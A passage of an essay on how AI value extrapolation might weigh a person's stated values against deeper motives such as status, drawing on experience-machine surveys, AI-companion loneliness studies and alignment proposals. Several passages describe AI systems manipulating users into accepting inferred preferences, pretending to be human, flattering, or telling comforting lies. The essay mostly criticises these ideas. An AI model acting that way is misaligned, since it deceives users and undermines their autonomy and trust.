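The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of whether people want more than experiences. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, including the experience of writing a great poem or of loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember having entered. Everyone else can use a machine too, so you needn't stay out to look after them. Many philosophers have concluded from people's reluctance to enter that a good life depends on more than how it feels.

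The thought experiment suits the question of extrapolation because anyone considering the machine knows the truth now and is choosing for a later self who won't. Railton's informed adviser is in a similar position, choosing for an actual person who knows less, and could decide that this person would be better off deceived. CEV might therefore recommend an illusion even though people who "knew more" would see through it.

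Shelly Kagan's version is closer to Ada's case. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his community respects him. In a second life he has exactly the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. The first life seems clearly better for him. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that when we compare such lives, we confuse what is good for the person with what is good for the world, since real achievements also help others. This could explain why we would rather Ada cured real patients than imaginary ones. It explains the businessman's case less well, because his misfortune in the second life is that nobody loves him.

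In most surveys, a majority rejects the machine. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students preferred reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the set-up, such as that the machine might break down. People also object less to artificial pleasure when it doesn't change what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when researchers replaced the machine with a pill that changes only how people feel. A pill that made Ada feel important might therefore bother people less than forged letters would.

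### Are people just attached to the life they have?

People may refuse the machine because they dislike abandoning the life they know, whether or not it is real. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. 87% preferred to stay when real life would mean a maximum security prison, and 50% did when it would mean being a millionaire in Monaco. The Monaco result is harder to reconcile with the view that people care greatly about reality. The groups were small, with at most about 24 students each. De Brigard still defends the explanation that people dislike abandoning the life they know in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which also mentions aversion to risk.

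Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Just over half of 82 students said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. But Boris would be much happier in the machine, so someone could value reality and still recommend the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one.

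The survey didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. This probably mattered little, because only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A bigger limitation is that people gave up nothing by choosing reality, so somebody who was almost certain that only happiness matters could still have picked the real life in case reality matters too. Together, the surveys suggest that most people give reality some weight, and that about half would trade it for a much more enjoyable life.

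Attachment to the present isn't always a bias either. Someone who leaves a familiar life, real or simulated, loses particular people. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine with enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% thought it best to accept. The figure was 68% among another 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would never be in contact again. The more obvious explanation for the difference is that the second group had lost the chance of real contact, though the example of family and friends may have made the machine seem more normal.

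This counts against treating belonging as a need that any suitable company would meet. If Ada refuses simulated friends because she loves the friends she has, she wants those particular people rather than friendship in general. But the second result suggests that many people would rather have simulated company than live without the people they love.

### What do AI companions provide?

AI companions are a milder version of the simulated friends, since their users normally know they are talking to an AI. They can supply unlimited warmth and praise. If Byrnes is right that Approval Reward responds to imagined approval, a chatbot's compliments might trigger it too.

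AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted with one daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so the sessions don't explain all of the improvement. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did, and about as much as talking to a stranger, because people felt heard.

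A two-week comparison was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how researchers had 296 first-year students text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write a sentence in a journal every day. Texting a student reduced loneliness, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced it no more than writing in the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam.

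Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students could get a lot from Sam but never give anything back, and that giving support makes people feel they matter. If so, a chatbot that only comforts people doesn't satisfy even the desire to feel important. The comparison wasn't perfectly fair, because the human pairs had met briefly in person and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

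What people believe about their companion also matters. PsyPost reports an experiment with 334 participants, who felt less close to a conversation partner when they thought it was an AI, whether or not it was. An AI that aimed only to make people feel close to it would therefore have a reason to pretend to be human.

### Do people who want more of it benefit?

*Wanting* something, or being driven to seek it, is different from *liking* it once you have it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both in 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it behave more or less as if it wanted a relationship with the user.

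At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the versions that avoided relationships, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their inclination to seek AI companionship in future rose by a similar amount. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across the whole experiment, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Another 45% came to both want it and like it more, so growing attachment did not usually come with liking the AI less. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

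These results are also a reason to worry about flattery. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that such early ratings overestimate how much people will later approve of a relationship-seeking AI. A 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, cited in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports that sycophantic AI also makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

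Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier and socialise less, but it is hard to tell why. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Loneliness fell very slightly on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the fall. People who chatted for longer each day ended the month slightly lonelier and socialised less with other people, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but not the time people spent chatting, so growing loneliness may have led people to chat more.

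Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, have the longest follow-up. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship later. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly through less time spent with people in person. The associations were weak, at about 0.02 standard deviations for the path through in-person contact. They may also arise because unhappy people withdraw from others and talk to chatbots instead.

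An experiment can separate these explanations by taking AI away. Zhao and colleagues had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the shorter one, and people saw more of others in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The longer break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about simulated friends. But some participants began asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, which suggests that useful help from AI can displace company by accident.

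### Would they endorse it?

None of these studies asked people whether, on reflection, they approved of wanting artificial company, but the participants' behaviour gives a few hints. After the student experiment ended, students who had texted a person were more likely to continue than those who had talked to Sam. Of the 439 Character.AI users in the follow-up, 108 had stopped using it. Participants who had gone two weeks without AI later reported less use than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. They may have wished they used it less, or misjudged how much they used it.

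Someone who wants a companion more while enjoying it less might resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but they might also be loyal to it, as people are to old friends whose company they enjoy less than they once did. Others could have good reasons to endorse artificial company. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student experiment, thinks AI companions might be valuable for isolated people, including some who are elderly. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance that users authorise from goals that a system imposes on them. A widower who knowingly chooses a simulated friend keeps control over how he lives, whereas the colonel never had that choice.

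Four weeks of data can correct a short extrapolation. For example, an AI that inferred what people want from their first conversation would make itself too warm, and many users would come to like it less. A long extrapolation is much harder to test. The four-week trials used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and even those fall far short of Nozick's experience machine. If today's AI companions fail to relieve loneliness, that may be because they are poor companions rather than because people need human ones. Even if a better companion relieved loneliness completely, its users might still want to matter to somebody.

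Long exposure could also change the answer. In the British trial, four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI moved people's view of it about 14 points from tool towards friend, and slightly increased their belief that AI systems are conscious. After a century of excellent simulated company, people might see no reason to prefer human company. They might want simulated friends in an extrapolation that included that century, but reject them in one where they had "grown up farther together" with other humans. In either case they would probably approve of the life they had come to know, so the AI couldn't use their approval to decide which history to model.

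## How could an extrapolation weigh stated values against deeper motives?

An AI can't rely on Ada's approval alone if she would come to approve of whichever life it modelled for her. It also needs a rule for cases where her stated value, saving lives, favours one project and a deeper motive, such as the desire for recognition, favours another. Most proposals resemble one of five simple rules or combine several.

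### Five rules for choosing Ada's project

Project P would save 60 lives and bring Ada recognition of 9 out of 10, while Project Q would save 100 lives and bring her recognition of 2. Suppose someone thinks of a third, Project R, which would save 95 lives and bring her recognition of 6. In the last row of the table, recognition is a proxy for respect.

| Rule | What the AI must know | P or Q? | With R available |
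|---|---|---|---|
| Follow stated values only | What Ada sincerely says she cares about | Q | Q |
| Follow deep motives only | Which motive drives her | P, if it is recognition | P, if it is recognition |
| Add the two with weights | Both, and how much each counts | Depends on the weight | R for a wide range of weights |
| Keep what she endorses after learning her own motives | Her motives, and her response to learning them | Depends on her response | Depends on her response |
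| Pursue stated values with a guaranteed minimum of belonging and respect | How much is enough | P if the minimum is above 2, otherwise Q | R if the minimum is above 2 but no more than 6 |

Following stated values needs the least information and lets Ada speak for herself, but it fails when people leave things out. Ada may never mention that she wants colleagues who notice her work, perhaps because the desire embarrasses her, and then spend ten unhappy years on a project nobody has heard of.

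To follow a person's deeper motives, an AI would have to identify them, which it can't do from behaviour or a brain scan without further assumptions. If Ada wanted to matter to people rather than be famous, the AI would have chosen the wrong project. Even if it had identified her motive correctly, it would abandon malaria research as soon as something else brought her more applause.

The endorsement rule avoids both mistakes when Ada can judge her motives calmly. But her wish for approval may shape what she endorses, and so may how she is told about her motives. An AI that began by telling her how much she craved applause might get a different answer from one that began with how many years she had worked without thanks.

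With a guaranteed minimum, the respect Ada needs doesn't have to come from the project. If she had good friends and colleagues who respected her, she could choose Q and still have enough. A minimum also avoids most of the conflict over rank, since everyone can have some respect. But a small error in setting it can matter a great deal. If respect had to come from the project and only P and Q were available, raising the minimum from 2 to 2.1 would result in 40 more deaths.

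### How much is recognition worth?

To add the two desires together, divide lives by 100 and recognition by 10, so that each runs from 0 to 1. Let w be the weight on recognition, which leaves 1 − w for lives:

- P scores 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.6 + 0.3w.
- Q scores 1(1 − w) + 0.2w, or 1 − 0.8w.
- R scores 0.95(1 − w) + 0.6w, or 0.95 − 0.35w.

Without R, P beats Q once w is above about 0.36. An AI that estimated w at 0.3 would choose Q, and one that estimated it at 0.4 would choose P, although nobody could measure a desire that precisely. With R available, both AIs would choose R, because it is the best option for any w between about 0.11 and 0.54.

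R is also the safest choice for an AI that knows nothing about w. At worst, it scores 0.3 less than the best option, compared with 0.4 for P and 0.7 for Q. So looking for better projects may help Ada more than refining the estimate of what she wants. But a project like R may not exist, and R still saves five fewer people than Q.

The effect of the weight also depends on the scales. If 200 lives counted as a full score instead of 100, P would beat Q once w exceeded about 0.22. So giving recognition a weight of 30% doesn't determine which project Ada should choose until the scales are set.

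Stuart Armstrong, who showed with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, argues in *Relative exchange rate between preferences* that a method should copy how people actually trade their preferences against one another, not decide this for them in advance. If Ada knowingly picked P over Q, her w would be at least 0.36, and if she then picked R over P, it would be at most 0.54. But copying her choices would also copy any excessive concern for status that affected them, which an extrapolation might need to correct.

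### Desires that don't simply add up

Armstrong starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons in a person's own thinking between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He admits that treating these thoughts as the person's preferences is an assumption that doesn't follow from the facts.

To find preferences that a person isn't currently thinking about, the AI would consider how they would answer short hypothetical questions. It wouldn't use long arguments, because those could create the preferences they were supposed to reveal. Similarly, *A theory of human values*, one of Armstrong's posts, excludes most of what people would want under the conditions of CEV, because those conditions are so far from ordinary life. CEV's results would matter only to people who already wish their preferences were closer to those results.

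The method then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations and combines them according to their strength, correcting mistaken beliefs along the way. In one of Armstrong's examples, a person wants to date someone because they think it would make them happy and respected. The AI would count happiness and respect as the preferences, and would discourage the relationship if it would bring neither. Respect therefore counts like anything else the person wants. Armstrong says the method would not make anyone good, so a selfish person would get a selfish result.

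He also separates preferences about the world from preferences about oneself, which he calls identity preferences. Wanting to understand black holes is different from wanting some human to understand them. Ada may want fewer people to die of malaria, and also want to be someone whose work prevented those deaths. If another scientist cured malaria tomorrow, only the first wish would come true.

Armstrong adds up preferences about the world but suggests combining identity preferences with a smooth minimum. This method scores an option mainly by the preference it satisfies least, so a lot of one thing can't make up for having almost none of another. He observes that most people would think it quite bad for everyone to live in total poverty, even with longer lives or more democracy to compensate.

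If both of Ada's desires were identity preferences, a strict minimum would score P at 0.6, Q at 0.2 and R at 0.6. A smooth minimum would break the tie in favour of R, because R does better than P on the other desire. Like a guaranteed minimum, this protects Ada from a life with almost no recognition, but it has no sharp cut-off at which 40 lives depend on a tenth of a point.

### What if Ada disowns the desire?

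Armstrong handles this case with meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises his procedure as sorting preferences by level and working down from the top. If Ada wishes she didn't care about recognition, the AI gives recognition less weight. But if her desire for recognition is strong and her wish is half-hearted, perhaps because scientists are supposed to be above such things, the AI would reduce the weight only a little.

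For an ordinary preference, Armstrong is willing to let disapproval reduce the weight to zero, in which case the AI would choose Q. He is less sure about identity preferences, because people can disown a key part of who they are. He suggests raising the starting point from which the method measures such a preference, so that it is less often the one in shortest supply. For example, the AI could add 0.5 to each project's recognition score before taking the minimum. P would then score 0.6, Q 0.7 and R 0.95. Q would win only if the addition exceeded 0.75. A mild rejection of the desire would therefore lead to R, and a very strong one to Q.

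In *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong adds that he is very reluctant to discard any preference completely. A weak preference makes little difference to most decisions, and he thinks most AI catastrophes involve goals that are too simple. His reluctance is a sensible precaution for a very powerful AI, but it means that someone who sincerely wants to be rid of a desire may never quite succeed.

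Dai objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. A man might wish that he felt no pity for outsiders. Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the man's ordinary preferences. That would protect the man's pity, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and that person could also protect a desire for status that Ada had good reasons to reject.

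People may also reject the result because a machine produced it. Armstrong expects many to answer "No! No machine will tell me what my preferences are". This reaction seems especially likely with status, because people who admit to wanting it can lose others' respect. He suggests involving people in working out their own values, which might help. He also suggests that the AI might subtly manipulate them into accepting the result. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and rebel more, which seems right. Manipulation would also make their later endorsement worthless as evidence.

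Armstrong thinks the method would at least avoid the worst outcomes. For example, it should keep an AI from ending all meaningful human contact to prevent pain, because most people's partial preferences clearly oppose total loneliness. Status is harder to protect this way when the AI has to combine many people's wishes. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers excluding hostile wishes, as Harsanyi did, but isn't sure how to tell them apart from a wish for higher status.

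### Wanting recognition without liking it

A person can also be at odds with a desire without having a considered view about it. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see one tray with five treats and another with two, and know that they will get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. Their choices suggest that they prefer two treats, but they would presumably be unhappy if an AI acted on this conclusion.

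Sotala therefore looks for values in feelings as well as choices. He proposes that a person's values are concepts that sum up situations in which the person's brain was rewarded, and that now feel good or bad in themselves. The rewards could come from food, emotions, moral intuitions and perhaps a basic need for relationships. If a concept keeps its appeal after the original reward disappears, he counts it as an intrinsic value. Ada's concern for patients would qualify if it outlasted the praise that produced it.

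An AI using this definition would work out what rewards Ada, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. It would give more weight to what she likes than to what she wants. If she craved recognition but felt nothing when she got it, Sotala thinks the craving would be closer to an unwanted compulsion, so the AI would give it little weight. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. It fits the finding that some users of AI companions came to want them more while liking them less.

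But people can also like something without endorsing it, as when someone enjoys humiliating a rival and is ashamed of it. If Ada enjoys applause but disowns her desire for it, Sotala's AI would find good feelings attached to applause and bad feelings attached to being a person who chases it. He admits that his framework doesn't fully explain such conflicts, but he suggests predicting how she would reason about them, considering each side in turn until one felt right. Her answer could depend on which dilemmas she considered first, because a value she had decided against once might be weaker in the next dilemma.

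Sotala sees an opportunity when a person's values could develop in several directions. An AI might nudge the person towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided they would approve of this by their present values. For status, this could mean encouraging everyone to care less about rank, which would prevent a lot of conflict but could also teach people to settle for too little.

To limit this danger, Sotala would have the AI judge its actions by the person's values. Before giving Ada a drug that removed her need for recognition, the AI would have to predict whether doing so would fit her values. If it wouldn't, the AI couldn't justify giving her the drug just because she would be content afterwards.

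### Asking people what they cherish

An AI could avoid guessing about hidden feelings by asking better questions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and politics. They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend, your need for one that is open is merely instrumental, but you may also want one that allows intimacy, which is something you value.

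Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what they paid attention to in similar choices and why it mattered to them, then wrote a short card describing the value. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

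Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. A value is wiser if it makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by clarifying what was important about it or by balancing it with something else. When most participants agreed, the researchers linked the two values, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

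To find the best values, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. If people judge value A wiser than B and value D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D. One value card, "Informed Autonomy", was the most common among women who had considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is encouraging evidence that relevant experience can gain influence without anyone choosing experts in advance, but it comes from a single value.

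Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair place in the graph. These figures show that people accepted the process, but not that the cards captured their motives. Someone whose conscious mind works like Alexander's press office would be comfortable with a card that listed only respectable motives.

A desire for status that someone disowns would probably never reach a card, because the interviewer checks that each criterion is something the person wants to uphold or cherish. If it did, participants would probably think a doctor wiser once she stopped worrying about her reputation and paid attention to her patient. The desire to belong has a better chance, as the restaurant example suggests. Ada might also produce a card that balanced her two desires, perhaps about finding useful work among people who appreciate it, and that card would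 favour R.

This filter helps if Ada disowns the desire, but not if she endorses it. If most participants thought it wiser not to care about recognition, their judgement would outweigh hers in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's stories might also have influenced participants. They designed the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom.

They prefer their approach to CEV because people can inspect the graph and trace each value back to those who expressed it, instead of trusting an AI's prediction of what they would want. But they concede that it can't settle questions that are fundamentally about who wins and who loses power. Contests for rank are often about this.

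### Starting with evolved desires

A proposal on LessWrong would count the desire for status from the beginning, whatever Ada said about it, if that desire is an evolved adaptation. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the evolved adaptations that make people prefer some outcomes to others. These include selfish desires, such as wanting all the money in the town's bank vaults, and the sense of fairness that helps people live together without stealing.

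The definition supplies the desires but not their weights. It ranks outcomes only partially. It clearly rules out killing everyone but leaves many other choices open. For example, it doesn't settle how much individual freedom a society should give up for cohesion, and it is unlikely to settle whether seven points of recognition are worth 40 lives.

One critic objected that human values include ambition, hierarchy and dominance, so they can't be the same as what is good or safe. The proposal's author answered that the definition covers only values that the great majority of people share. That definition doesn't exclude status, because people can share a desire and still come into conflict over it.

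Some evolved desires also suit modern life badly. People love sugar and fat, which were scarce for their ancestors and now contribute to diabetes and heart disease. According to the proposal, societies mostly leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warnings and social pressure when the danger is greater. Most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. If a desire is seriously maladaptive and has no easy fix, the AI should discuss with people what they would want under conditions like those of CEV, though perhaps with only limited extrapolation.

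Ada's disapproval would therefore matter most if her desire for status were also maladaptive. Whether she approves of a trait is separate from whether it is adaptive. She might disown a habit of boasting that would have greatly helped her ancestors, and cherish a concern for distant strangers that does nothing for her genes. The author regards people's ability to reflect and overrule their instincts as an adaptation too, which gives her disapproval some weight, but the proposal doesn't specify when people should follow reflection over instinct. A commenter concluded that the proposal was continuous with CEV and not really an alternative, and the author largely agreed.

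### Limits on the AI

Another approach is to restrict how an AI may treat people, whatever they turn out to want. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan argue for aligning AI to human aspirations rather than human flaws. An AI should try to solve the user's problem competently, while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Unlike a guaranteed minimum of respect, these requirements limit what the AI does without guaranteeing Ada anything in particular.

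Kazeev and Phan argue that people say they value well-being and close relationships but pursue income and status beyond the point where these reliably make their lives better. They cite the fall in well-being among people under 25 in several rich countries over the past two decades. That fall is consistent with their argument but doesn't show that chasing status caused it.

If Ada disowned her desire for recognition, an AI built this way would presumably help her with Q, since she aspires to save lives. If she embraced the desire, it could help her seek recognition by honest means. It couldn't forge letters from admirers in either case. Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI judged only by results would learn to tell useful lies, because inflated confidence can keep people going. Such an AI might tell Ada that her obscure project was famous to keep her from quitting. They treat honesty as a limit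 that good results can't override, so they would forbid the lie even if an extrapolated Ada approved of it.

This removes one of the worst dangers of following deep motives, but it doesn't settle how much weight the AI should give to recognition. By Kazeev and Phan's own test, people may legitimately differ over a trade-off when no outside standard shows that one side is right and neither choice breaks the floor. No standard outside Ada's values determines how much recognition a scientist should want. Some people also aspire to greatness, so the desire for status can't simply go on the list of flaws.

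*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions the idea of finding the right preferences and satisfying them. It rejects treating preferences as the basis for describing people or deciding what an AI should do. According to Kazeev and Phan, the alternative is for everyone with a stake in an AI's behaviour to negotiate the standards it should follow. They worry that people with bad values would write those values into the agreement. For example, people who already have high status might bargain to protect it.

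All five rules consult only Ada, but negotiation would also include the other people her choice affects. Q would save 40 more people than P, and those patients would be unlikely to agree to an AI that chose P because its user enjoyed applause. They might accept one that suggested R if Ada was likely to abandon Q after a few years without thanks. The AI would then consider her desire for recognition because it affected whether she could keep working, even if she disowned the desire and nobody ever decided whether it was truly hers.
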